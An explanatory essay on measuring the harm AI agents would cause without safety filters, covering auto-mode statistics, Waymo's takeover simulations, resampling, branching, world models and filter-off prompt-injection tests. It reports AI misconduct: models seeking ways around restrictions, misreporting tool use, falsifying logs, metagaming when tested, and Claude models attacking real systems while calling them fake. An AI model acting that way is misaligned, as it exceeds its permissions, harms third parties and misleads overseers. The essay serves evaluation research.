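Anthropic has published a comparison of manually approved and auto-mode Claude Code sessions. It resembles a comparison of a lenient and a strict judge but doesn't meet most of the conditions for one. In May and June 2026, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Anthropic found harm at or above that level that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. The rate was also higher for manually approved sessions at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

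Auto mode was not yet the default, so users chose the mode themselves. Those who chose auto mode may have had better backups, simpler tasks or more experience with agents. Strictness also varied among users of manual approval. By June, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Some of the harm in manual sessions may therefore have come from commands that ran without a prompt.

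The safety pipeline chose the sessions, and that alone could produce the gap. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful, and the pipeline flagged all 63. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions, the harmful share would be 6.3%. If it flagged 2,625 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because blocked commands triggered more flags, the share would be 2.4%, although seriously harmful sessions were equally common in both modes. If it flagged auto-mode sessions less often than manual ones, the true gap would be larger than the published one. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

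The figures are still evidence about the whole system, which includes Claude, the check, the user and the kind of work people gave it. Among flagged sessions, serious unrequested harm was less than half as common in auto mode, which is some evidence that replacing human approval with a classifier did not make Claude Code more dangerous in practice. The study with 1,053 testers is stronger evidence about the checks, because the testers and auto mode judged the same commands.

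Neither comparison measures how often Claude attempts something harmful. The 2.4% for auto mode and 6.3% for manual mode count only harm that got through, so they depend on both the attempt rate and the miss rate. If we take the miss rates from the tester study, 11% for auto mode and 86.4% for people, and assume one attempt per harmful session, Claude would have made a serious attempt in about 22% of flagged auto-mode sessions and 7% of flagged manual sessions. The published figures that make auto mode look safer are therefore compatible with Claude attempting more harm in it. They don't establish that it does, because planted commands may be easier for a classifier to recognise than real ones, auto-mode sessions may run longer, and the pipeline may have selected sessions differently in the two modes.

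When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August, it could have made a better comparison by switching a random half of the accounts first. It could then have compared all sessions from both halves, flagged or not, grouped by the default each account was given. This would still have measured the effect of the whole mode, which also encourages Claude to keep working without asking questions and suspends users' broadest permission rules. To compare Claude's own conduct, evaluators would also need the commands it proposed in each group, including those that auto mode blocked and those that users refused.

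## Can the missing part of an episode be simulated?

An evaluator can also leave the real system alone and simulate what would have followed a blocked action. The simulation has to predict how the surroundings would have responded and what the agent would have done next. Self-driving cars are the easiest case. When a test car seems about to do something dangerous, a safety driver takes over, so nobody sees what the car would have done. But the company can rerun the driving software in simulation from the moment of the takeover. It usually becomes clear within seconds whether two vehicles would have collided.

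### Waymo's takeovers

Waymo runs a driverless taxi service. During 2019 its cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, with a trained operator in the driver's seat. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how the company worked out what would have happened if the operators had not taken over:

1. Load the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover into a simulator, along with the recorded sensor data.
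2. Let the driving software steer the simulated car, using the version that the real car had at the time.
3. Check whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded path of another road user. If it doesn't, record no contact.
4. If it does, replace that road user's recorded path with a model of how a person would have braked or swerved, and check again.
5. If the two still touch, estimate the severity from the impact speed, the angle and what the car hit.

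The software version matters because Waymo had used these same takeovers to improve later versions, which would therefore have looked too good.

The fourth step removes false collisions. For example, a car might slow for a pedestrian near a crossing until the operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross and speeds up again. In the simulation, the car keeps slowing, and the recorded car behind it continues at full speed and drives through it. The real driver behind would have braked. Waymo therefore models each person with a response time and limits on braking and steering, which it set using records of real collisions and near-collisions.

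| | Actual | Simulated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts of any kind | 18 | 29 | 47 |
| Contacts severe enough to set off an airbag | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Contacts likely to cause severe injury | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One of the actual contacts, a rear-end collision that set off an airbag, happened during a further 65,000 miles with no operator in the car. That leaves two actual airbag-level collisions and five simulated ones in the miles with operators, so counting only the actual collisions would have missed five of the seven.

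More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. Since 27 takeovers led to contact only in the simulation, there must have been at least 27,000 takeovers, or about one every 230 miles. Only a tiny fraction of them were related to safety, so the 99.9% figure doesn't mean that operators who feared a crash were nearly always wrong.

### Seconds ahead, with one response per driver

The simulation covers only the first few seconds and stops at the first impact. This leaves out little here, because in police records for similar roads, no later impact was worse than the first in 99% of collisions between vehicles and 95% of fatal collisions.

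A bigger limitation is that the models produce a single response to each situation, although real drivers vary. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated collisions might not have happened, and that some takeovers without simulated contact might have ended in a crash if the other driver had been distracted. If the 27,000 or more takeovers had carried an average risk of one in 1,000, they would have produced about 27 contacts that the simulation doesn't show, roughly as many as it found.

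The method is also more likely to catch false collisions than missed ones, because it models another driver's reaction only when the paths overlap. Suppose a driver drifts into the Waymo car's lane, the operator takes over and sounds the horn, and the driver pulls back. Without the horn, the driver might have kept drifting, but in the recording the other car pulls back, so its path never overlaps with the simulated Waymo car's.

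Some simulated results depend on a judgement about how one person would have acted. In one of the five simulated airbag collisions, a car came the wrong way down the Waymo car's lane late at night. Waymo assumed that the other driver was badly impaired or tired and would have kept going. In the simulation, the Waymo car stops and the other car hits it at 29 mph. If Waymo had assumed a more alert driver, there might have been no collision.

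### The driverless record

Waymo has since removed the operators, so we can compare the simulated estimate with driving that nobody interrupted. Waymo says its cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by March 2026, including 80.6 million in Phoenix.

| Phoenix | Airbag-level crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| 2019 with operators, actual only | 0.33 |
| 2019 with operators, actual and simulated | 1.15 |
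| Driverless, to March 2026 | 0.32 |
| Human drivers (Waymo's benchmark) | 1.38 |

The driverless rate is less than a third of the rate estimated from the 2019 simulation. With only seven events, the 2019 figure could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.4, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The simulation may have overestimated the danger, but Waymo has also had years to improve the software, and the roads and vehicles have changed. Even if the simulation had missed half of the true danger in 2019, a sevenfold improvement since then would have produced the same record. There is no sign in this comparison that the simulation missed a large danger, but we can't use it to determine how accurate the simulation was.

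The simulation had too little data to be useful for serious injuries. With no severe events in 6.1 million miles, the rule of three puts the rate below about 0.5 per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Phoenix is 0.12 per million miles, so people driving the same distance would probably have had one such crash or none. The driverless miles established the difference. Waymo's Phoenix rate is now 0.01, and in September 2026 Waymo reported 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than the human benchmark over 270 million miles in five cities.

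Most blocked actions by a coding agent are harder to simulate than a takeover. A deletion may matter only when somebody looks for the file weeks later, and the agent may take hundreds of further steps, each depending on the output of the last.

### Resampling the next response

Evaluators can run an agent again to find out what it would have done next. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI in June 2026, describes a way to do this on a large scale, although its purpose was to predict how a new model would behave after release. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next response. A separate model graded these responses for misconduct, and the share of bad responses was the forecast. After the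 release, the researchers graded real conversations with the new model in the same way and compared the rates.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four model releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For the last, GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast rates in 20 categories, such as hateful content, invented facts and lying about tool use. They fixed these forecasts before looking at the actual rates, although they had improved the method after the model's release. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

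That sounds better than it is, because some kinds of misconduct are much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the rates ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000 responses. Our calculation from the published rates for that model gives a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. Williams and colleagues also found that the simulation had no overall advantage over this assumption. The simulation was more useful where behaviour did change. In 13 cases where the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly 12 times, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts.

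The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

### Was it the conversations or the environment?

The researchers traced this error by also running GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. Write $r_{\text{old}}$ for its simulated rate on the previous model's conversations, $r_{\text{own}}$ for its simulated rate on its own, and $r_{\text{real}}$ for its actual rate. Then

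$$\frac{r_{\text{real}}}{r_{\text{old}}} = \frac{r_{\text{real}}}{r_{\text{own}}} \times \frac{r_{\text{own}}}{r_{\text{old}}}.$$

In the first ratio on the right, the model and the kind of conversation are the same, so any difference comes from the simulated environment. In the second, only the conversations differ. The largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfectly simulated environment, the worst error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking error. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate responses and the software behind ChatGPT. They have since fixed this difference.

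This matters for a filtered agent because an evaluator who reruns the same agent from its own logged sessions has no mismatch in the conversations. Any remaining mismatch comes from the environment, which for a blocked action includes everything the action would have changed.

A companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It applied the method to WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were roughly right for ordinary chat, but the errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to agents and tools, such as claiming to have finished work that wasn't done.

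Resampling helps evaluators because it uses real requests, which give the model less reason to suspect a test, and because no harmful action runs. But it finds only behavior common enough to appear in the sample. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not show up in a sample of one million. They also resampled only one response per conversation. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their early forecasts, but a blocked deletion is different because much of the harm may come from what the agent does in later steps.

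### Simulated tools

An agent's session can continue only if something supplies the output of each command. Williams and colleagues note that rebuilding every outside system exactly may be impossible, and that letting an untested model act on the live systems could cause the harm they are trying to forecast. They instead had another language model write the output, and tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent.

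The simulating model had four sources of help:

- the original session, so that an identical command could get an identical result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could really run commands that needed no network
- a database of past commands and their outputs from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

To test the result, the researchers showed a judge (also a language model) the shared start of a session with one real and one simulated ending, and asked which ending was real. Without these aids, the judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four, it picked the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, so it could no longer tell the two apart.

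This shows that the endings look real, but a realistic output can still be wrong. For the mass kill across two thousand pods, for example, a simulator could return a long list of terminated processes or a permission error. Both would look convincing, but the estimated harm depends entirely on which one it returns.

The aids also help less with blocked actions than with ordinary ones. The original session contains a refusal where the output should be. If the database comes from sessions behind the same filter, it contains refusals for similar commands too. Read-only access can show which branches exist on a shared server, but not whether the server would have accepted the deletion. The copy of the code is the most useful of the four for a blocked command because the deletion can run there and remove files, but it has the same limits as any isolated copy.

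### Replaying an incident

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes using replay to test new safeguards. The company had paused internal access to a model built to work alone for long periods, because the model kept looking for ways around restrictions when something blocked it. OpenAI then rebuilt a small set of the environments where the model had misbehaved and ran the model in them again with a monitor that reviews the whole session. The new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

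A footnote adds that the model would not necessarily take the same misaligned action each time, because of chance and imperfections in the rebuilt environments. The monitor's catch rate should therefore be calculated only from replays in which the model misbehaves again. Suppose a company replays 20 incidents, the model misbehaves again in 12, and the monitor catches 10 of those. The catch rate is 10 out of 12, or 83%. Dividing by all 20 would give 50%, because the eight replays with nothing to catch would count as misses. Counting those eight as successes would be just as wrong and would give 90%.

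The eight quiet sessions contain information about the agent. Two agents could each cause 100 incidents in 10,000 sessions for different reasons. One might have a 1% chance of misbehaving in any session, while the other misbehaves every time in 100 particular situations and never anywhere else. They look equally dangerous in the logs, but if the company replays all 100 incidents from each, the first agent will misbehave about once and the second 100 times. The second agent's problem is easier to find and fix, since the first could misbehave anywhere. A low repeat rate can also mean that the company rebuilt the environments badly, so it should check whether the agent at least reaches the same decision point.

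One of the missed cases shows how severity can depend on luck. The model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on its pod, but the command timed out and never ran. The event was minor if rated by its result, but an evaluator rating the agent would want to know what such a command usually does.

### Branching from a snapshot

Evaluators can measure the effect of a block by branching. They save the complete state just before the blocked action, including the files, the databases and the agent's conversation, and start several runs from it. In some runs the command goes through, and in others the filter blocks it. Both groups have the same history, so apart from chance, any difference between them comes from the block. As with random release, the evaluator can allow only that command or leave the filter off for the rest of the run.

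Some test environments now include this. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for agents that use tools over many turns. It records how each action changes the simulated system and can apply alternative interventions at chosen branch points.

With a fixed number of runs, it is usually better to use many snapshots than to repeat a few. Suppose an evaluator takes $n$ snapshots and lets the blocked command go through $K$ times from each. Let $\sigma_B^2$ be the variance in expected harm between snapshots and $\sigma_W^2$ the variance between runs from the same snapshot. The variance of the estimated average harm is

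$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_B^2 + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{K}\right).$$

Extra runs per snapshot reduce only the error from random variation between runs of the same snapshot. Suppose the evaluator can do 300 runs in total, and half of the snapshots always lead to harm while the other half never do. One run from each of 300 snapshots gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points, while ten runs from each of 30 snapshots gives about 9. If every snapshot instead had a 50% chance of harm, the two designs would be equally good. Repeated runs are still useful for finding out which situations are dangerous, because one run can't distinguish a reliable failure from bad luck.

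Branching is possible only if someone saved the state in time or can rebuild it. The runs must also be long enough for the harm to appear. An agent that deletes a colleague's branches and ends the session a minute later will look harmless if the simulation doesn't include the colleague.

### World models trained on filtered logs

When there is no environment to run, researchers can train a world model to imitate one. The model learns from recorded sessions how the environment responds to actions, and the agent then acts inside it. Liu and colleagues, whose measurements showed how badly reweighting works for language-model agents, built a world model called ADWM as an alternative. After the agent chooses an action, ADWM generates a compressed version of what the agent would see next, which the agent reads before choosing again. Another component predicts the reward. ADWM generates each observation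 as a whole, starting from random noise and refining it, so an early wrong word can't cause errors in the rest of the observation. Errors can still build up from one step to the next.

In six comparisons on four benchmarks, including online shopping and household tasks in a text game, ADWM ranked versions of an agent without running any of them in the real environment. Its rank correlation with the true order ranged from 0.67 to 0.90 and averaged 0.82. The best of the older methods averaged 0.48.

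These results are encouraging for a hard problem, but the test was fairly easy. Five of the six comparisons had only five versions to rank, which the researchers made by replacing none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of an agent's actions with random ones. With so few versions, the uncertainty is also large, and the interval for the lowest correlation runs from −0.91 to 1. Liu and colleagues measured whether the predicted order was right, but not whether the predicted values were accurate, and a company would need accurate values to know whether its unfiltered agent would do harm in 0.3% or 3% of sessions.

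A safety filter creates a more basic problem, because logs made behind it contain no states that follow a harmful action. In the branch example, the agent tries to delete shared branches in 300 sessions, and the filter refuses each time. A world model trained on that log will learn that this command produces a refusal, as if that were how the server works. If the evaluator then switched off the filter in the simulation, the world model would still return refusals. The estimated loss would be zero branches, when the true figure with the filter silently absent is 3,600.

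Removing the refusals from the training data doesn't solve this. The world model's predictions for blocked commands must then be extrapolated from similar commands that ran, such as deletions of local branches, which did no damage. A regression model fitted to the actions that ran has the same problem. ADWM would be particularly prone to it because it is designed to keep simulated sessions close to the recorded ones. Liu and colleagues say their experiments do not cover agents whose behaviour lies entirely outside the recorded data.

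The missing states have to come from other sources. Waymo set its models of human reactions using collisions and near-collisions involving other drivers, and estimated severity from national crash databases. A company with a coding agent could do something similar. Its engineers delete branches and stop processes on purpose, so their command histories show what the server returns when it accepts such a command. Old incident reports show how long it took someone to notice a loss and whether a backup existed. These records don't give the exact result of a particular blocked command, but they let the simulation include damage. The company can then run the agent in the simulation to see how it reacts to that damage.

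### One session rather than the average

Reruns show what usually happens from a given point. Someone investigating an incident may instead want to know what would have happened on that one occasion, for instance to decide whether the filter saved a customer's data. Even a perfect simulator may not be able to show this.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, explain part of the difference. In their example, a car approaches a junction and a red car emerges from a side street. We ask what the camera would have recorded if the first car had accelerated. A world model that sees only the approach and the new action may produce a convincing video with no red car in it, although the red car would have emerged anyway. If $H$ is the history up to the change, $F$ is what really happened afterwards, $a'$ is the imagined action and $w$ is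 the hidden state of the world, the world model gives a video $Y$ the probability

$$\sum_w \Pr(w \mid H)\,\Pr(Y \mid w, a'),$$

when the question calls for

$$\sum_w \Pr(w \mid H, F)\,\Pr(Y \mid w, a').$$

The second formula uses everything that happened to work out what the world was like, then changes the action, then predicts the result. The causal theorist Judea Pearl calls these steps abduction, action and prediction. Zhang and colleagues tested two driving models in a simulator where they could run the same world again with a different action, a clear case of branching. Both models failed to match what actually happened. They did much better when the researchers moved what the camera had recorded into the new viewpoint and let the models fill in only the rest. The tests covered short periods in which other drivers would not have had time to react. Waymo's method similarly keeps the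 recorded paths of other road users.

The log after a blocked command is therefore still useful, because it may contain facts that the block didn't affect. It doesn't show how the session would have gone without the block. Suppose 70% of projects like this one have a backup. A simulation that uses only the log before the block would put the chance of permanent loss at 30%. But if the agent listed the backups ten steps after the block and found none, that chance is 100% for this session.

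The agent's own choices are harder to determine. Suppose that in reruns, the agent asks the user after 50% of refusals and otherwise retries. When the deletion succeeds, it continues to the next repository 40% of the time and otherwise stops. In the actual episode, the filter refused the command and the agent asked the user. Would it have continued to the next repository if the deletion had succeeded?

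The reruns can't settle this, because nobody can observe both reactions in the same session. Perhaps the chance events that made the agent ask would also have made it stop, in which case it would never have gone on. Perhaps they would have made it bolder. If $q$ is the probability of what the agent really did and $p$ is the average probability of what we are asking about, the answer for this session lies between

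$$\frac{\max(0,\,p+q-1)}{q} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\min(p,q)}{q}.$$

With $p = 0.4$ and $q = 0.5$, that is anywhere from 0% to 80%. More reruns would make the estimates of $p$ and $q$ more precise but would not narrow this range.

An exact answer requires an assumption about how the real and imagined sessions share their randomness. A common one, the Gumbel-max model, treats the agent as adding a random number to the score of each option and choosing the highest total:

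$$A = \arg\max_a\,[\log \pi(a \mid s) + G_a].$$

In the imagined session, the agent keeps the same random numbers $G_a$ for any option that also appears in the real one. Asking and retrying are different options from going on and stopping, so the agent's real choice gives no information about the imagined one, and the answer is 40%. Other models fit the same reruns equally well but give 0% or 80%. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) warns that choosing one such model can lead to invalid conclusions, and calculates bounds that hold for every model compatible with the data.

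Two further assumptions are meant to keep the bounds from becoming too wide. One is that observing an outcome can't make it less likely in the imagined case. These assumptions help only where the real and imagined steps share possible outcomes, and few outcomes can follow both a refusal and a successful deletion.

Lally and colleagues also allow for error in the estimated probabilities. Their example is a sepsis patient for whom a different dose at one step seems to prevent a bad outcome. With slightly different probabilities that still fit the data, the patient might have done badly anyway. In the branch example, if the 40% came from 50 reruns, the true average could be as high as 55%, and the upper limit for this one session would rise from 80% to 100%. An investigator could then say nothing about whether the agent would have gone on to the next repository that day. A company deciding whether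 to keep the filter could still use the average, which would be between 26% and 55% based on the same 50 reruns.

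## What does testing with the filter off show?

Evaluators can also run the agent with the filter off, in an isolated environment where it can't delete anyone's files, and then run the same tasks with the filter on. Each set of runs is called an arm. In the filter-off arm, the agent works through the whole task without being blocked, so evaluators don't have to infer what it would have done after a block.

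### What each arm measures

Testing with the filter off measures how often an agent attempts harmful actions and how much damage those attempts do in the test environment, while testing with the filter on measures how much harm still gets through.

| | Tasks with harm, filter off | Tasks with harm, filter on |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 100 | 10 |
| Second agent | 20 | 10 |

Testing only with the filter on would make the two agents look equally dangerous. Testing with it off as well shows that the first agent does harm five times as often as the second without a filter, and that the filter is much less effective against the second agent's attempts.

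The difference between the filter-on and filter-off arms includes the agent's reaction to being refused. To measure the filter's verdicts alone, evaluators can have the filter record its decisions in the filter-off arm without enforcing them. LeanGuard did something similar by replaying its unguarded episodes.

The estimand in the filter-off arm depends on what the agent reads about the filter. If the agent's instructions are the same in both arms, the result is the harm under silent absence, meaning the filter is off and the agent hasn't been told. If the instructions say that nothing will stop it, the result is the harm when the agent believes nothing will be blocked. Switching modes in a product can mix the two, because auto mode also changes Claude's instructions.

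Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Red-teamers who target a filtered system look for dangerous actions that the filter misses, and how many they find depends on their skill and effort. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode with Apollo Research's help, the miss rate on Apollo's simulated attacks fell to 7%. Claude chose none of those actions, so the figure would be the same for an agent that never attempted anything dangerous. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for real traffic.

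### 72 attacks, ten times each

Anthropic commissioned an outside evaluator, Trajectory Labs, to run a test with both arms, and published the results in August 2026. The test covered indirect prompt injection, in which somebody hides hostile instructions in material that the agent will read. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each on the versions of Claude Code and Codex that were public on 17 July. An attack counted as a success if it would have led to irreversible harm outside the test, such as a leak of sensitive data.

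| Model | Successful attacks, filter off | Successful attacks, filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The filters were auto mode for Claude and Auto-review, the equivalent in Codex, for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude resisted nearly all of these attacks without auto mode, so its better result in the filter-on column doesn't show that auto mode is the better filter. If the 0.09% covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 runs. With two expected, there is about a one in seven chance of seeing none even if auto mode does nothing. The test is therefore good evidence that Claude resists these attacks but very weak evidence about auto mode. Auto-review had more attacks to stop, and successes fell by 69%, from 137 to 42 in 720 runs.

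Besides checking actions, auto mode scans what tools return and adds a warning to Claude's input when something looks like a prompt injection. Even a clear difference between the arms would therefore not have shown how much of it came from blocking.

No successes in 720 runs against a model is less impressive than it sounds, because ten runs of one scenario are not ten separate tests. If a model resists an attack once, it will probably resist the same attack again. With $n$ scenarios, $K$ runs of each, and a correlation $\rho$ between runs of the same scenario, the results contain about as much information as

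$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nK}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent runs. By the rule of three, the upper limit on a model's true success rate is then:

| Correlation between repeats | Equivalent independent runs | Upper limit after no successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.2% |

We can't tell from the zeros which row is right, because every run had the same result. All three limits also depend on the 72 scenarios being a fair sample of the attacks an agent would meet.

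Repetition makes the Codex figures less certain too. The 42 successes could be 42 scenarios that worked once each, or about four that worked nearly every time. In the second case, the true rate could be from about 1.5% to 14%. The comparison between the arms is more reliable because both used the same scenarios. If 14 scenarios always succeeded with the filter off and four of those still did with it on, ten scenarios would have changed, all in the same direction. If the filter made no difference, the chance of that would be about one in 500.

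Anthropic paid for the test, and a company that commissions a test can usually influence whether the public sees the results. But Anthropic had no access to the scenarios beforehand. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the models in the results. This could have hurt Anthropic's results or helped them, because attacks tuned on one Claude model may work better on its relatives, or Anthropic may have fixed the older model's weaknesses in the newer ones. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models also ran at different effort settings, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published.

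The filter-off rates measure how the models respond to somebody else's hostile instructions, so we can't infer from them how often Claude would try something like the mass kill across two thousand pods, where nobody had attacked it.

### Who can test a model without safeguards?

A developer can switch off its own filter, but outside evaluators need the developer's permission and need to know which safeguards are off. Removing an external filter doesn't change the model's parameters, whereas a "helpful-only" model, which developers train to follow instructions without refusing, has different ones. A helpful-only model helps evaluators find out what a model can do, but it may carry out requests that the deployed model would refuse even without a filter. An evaluator who wants to know what the deployed agent would do should therefore ask for the deployed model with the filter off.

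Developers describe some of these versions in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 describes a version with relevant safeguards lifted that only a small number of trusted partners can use. The company rated the overall risk from misalignment as low. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers have evaluated biological risk mainly for ordinary public release and less consistently for trusted-access programmes like this one. This gap matters because trusted partners may be the people using the model with the fewest checks.

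In the European Union, developers that sign the voluntary European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) accept specific duties about access:

- After release, they give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safety mitigations. Access includes the models' written reasoning where it is available.
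- Before release, evaluation teams get the version with the fewest mitigations "as appropriate", under suitable security measures. The Code treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations.
- The developer's report to the EU's AI Office has to compare the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when evaluators have drawn out the model's full abilities.

The last duty comes close to requiring a paired test, although the text doesn't require both halves to use the same tasks. If a developer can show that a model is about as safe as one already assessed, it need not bring in outside evaluators before release or provide the access afterwards. A developer may also skip outside evaluators before release if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

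These duties cover only models with "systemic risk". The chairs who led the drafting assumed the duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text. Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. An agent that carelessly deletes a colleague's branches would probably fall outside all four, so an evaluator interested in everyday damage can't count on the Code for access.

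Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures under the AI Act, the law behind the Code. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, objects that developers still decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose that these were choices. A developer that chose easy tasks for its tests with the filter off could report a low rate of harm without breaking any rule about access.

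### Does the agent know it is a test?

Even with full access, an evaluator sees only how the agent behaves in a test. The agent may also detect that it is being evaluated, which METR (2026), an independent evaluator, calls evaluation awareness. METR's report reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users or developer. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for several weeks without a major incident. That is sensible, but Anthropic releases its models with safeguards, so the lack of major incidents is partly due to them.

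OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) measured how this awareness develops. During one stretch of training for o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. The training was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no alignment tests. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero.

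The researchers also tracked "metagaming", a broader category that includes any reasoning about how someone outside the scenario might grade or monitor the model. More recent training runs also showed an increase in metagaming. It was rare in real use, where reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal Codex conversations and 0.03% of responses in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The released o3 did it in 58.3% of runs on a test with an impossible coding task. The samples come from different models, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that such tests lead a model to reason in ways it usually wouldn't.

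These figures count only what a model writes down. On a test in which o3 could falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs late in that training to 2.7% in the released model, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned not to mention the grader.

Suppose the agent thinks a share $w$ of its runs are fake, does harm in a share $h_F$ of those, and does harm in a share $h_R$ of the runs it thinks are real. Its overall harm rate is

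$$w\,h_F + (1-w)\,h_R.$$

In a test, $w$ is usually higher than in deployment. If the agent behaves better when it suspects a test, the filter-off arm will make it look too safe. If it is reckless because it thinks nothing is real, the arm will make it look too dangerous. Evaluators could group the runs by what the agent says about its surroundings and report each group separately, but only if those statements reliably predict how it acts.

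### Tests that reached real systems

Anthropic has evidence from seven runs of cybersecurity exercises in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open.

Anthropic first reported that the models had attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of a simulation. In its September 2026 alignment assessment, it withdrew that explanation because it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements. The clearest case was Claude Mythos 5, which kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic showed other copies of the same model each piece of evidence from the session separately, and they judged 79% of the pieces to be likely signs of a real system.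 During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs at only 1% of its steps.

Anthropic then reran the session from a point shortly before the harm and changed the evidence about whether the system was real. With signs that it was, the share of runs in which Mythos 5 wrote that the system was real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. It abandoned its original plan in every run only when it was told outright that the system was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

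Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. In reruns, adding more evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, and the model still engaged the target about two-thirds of the time. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, and an explicit message from the user reduced it to zero. For this model, evaluators would learn more by varying the agent's permissions than by making the test look more realistic.

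These reruns start partway through a session, after the model had already committed itself, so they don't show how often it would get into that position. Anthropic therefore built new simulated exercises that could only be solved by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively. In every harmful run, the model had written that something about the setting was fake. In about a quarter of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 accepted that the systems were real but decided that the people were bots or actors.

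These results don't rule out that Mythos 5 does severe harm even when it believes everything is real. Only 27 of its 150 runs ended without severe harm. Even if it believed everything was real in all 27, the rule of three would allow a harm rate of up to 11% in such cases. The incident also suggests that the model sometimes calls its surroundings fake so that it can carry on. If so, it could do the same in deployment.

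### From a test rate to a deployment rate

Results also vary widely between filter-off tests. Anthropic's second set of scenarios used ordinary software tasks that the agent could finish only by crossing the boundary of a simulated test environment.

| Model | Severe harm in the security exercise | Tried to cross the boundary in software work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
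| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

An evaluator who saw only the first column would prefer Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5.1, even though Mythos 5.1 does much better in the second. Anthropic had run alignment tests on all its models before release, but they gave no warning of misconduct this serious. None of the tests combined an exercise that couldn't be solved within its limits with mixed signals about whether it was real.

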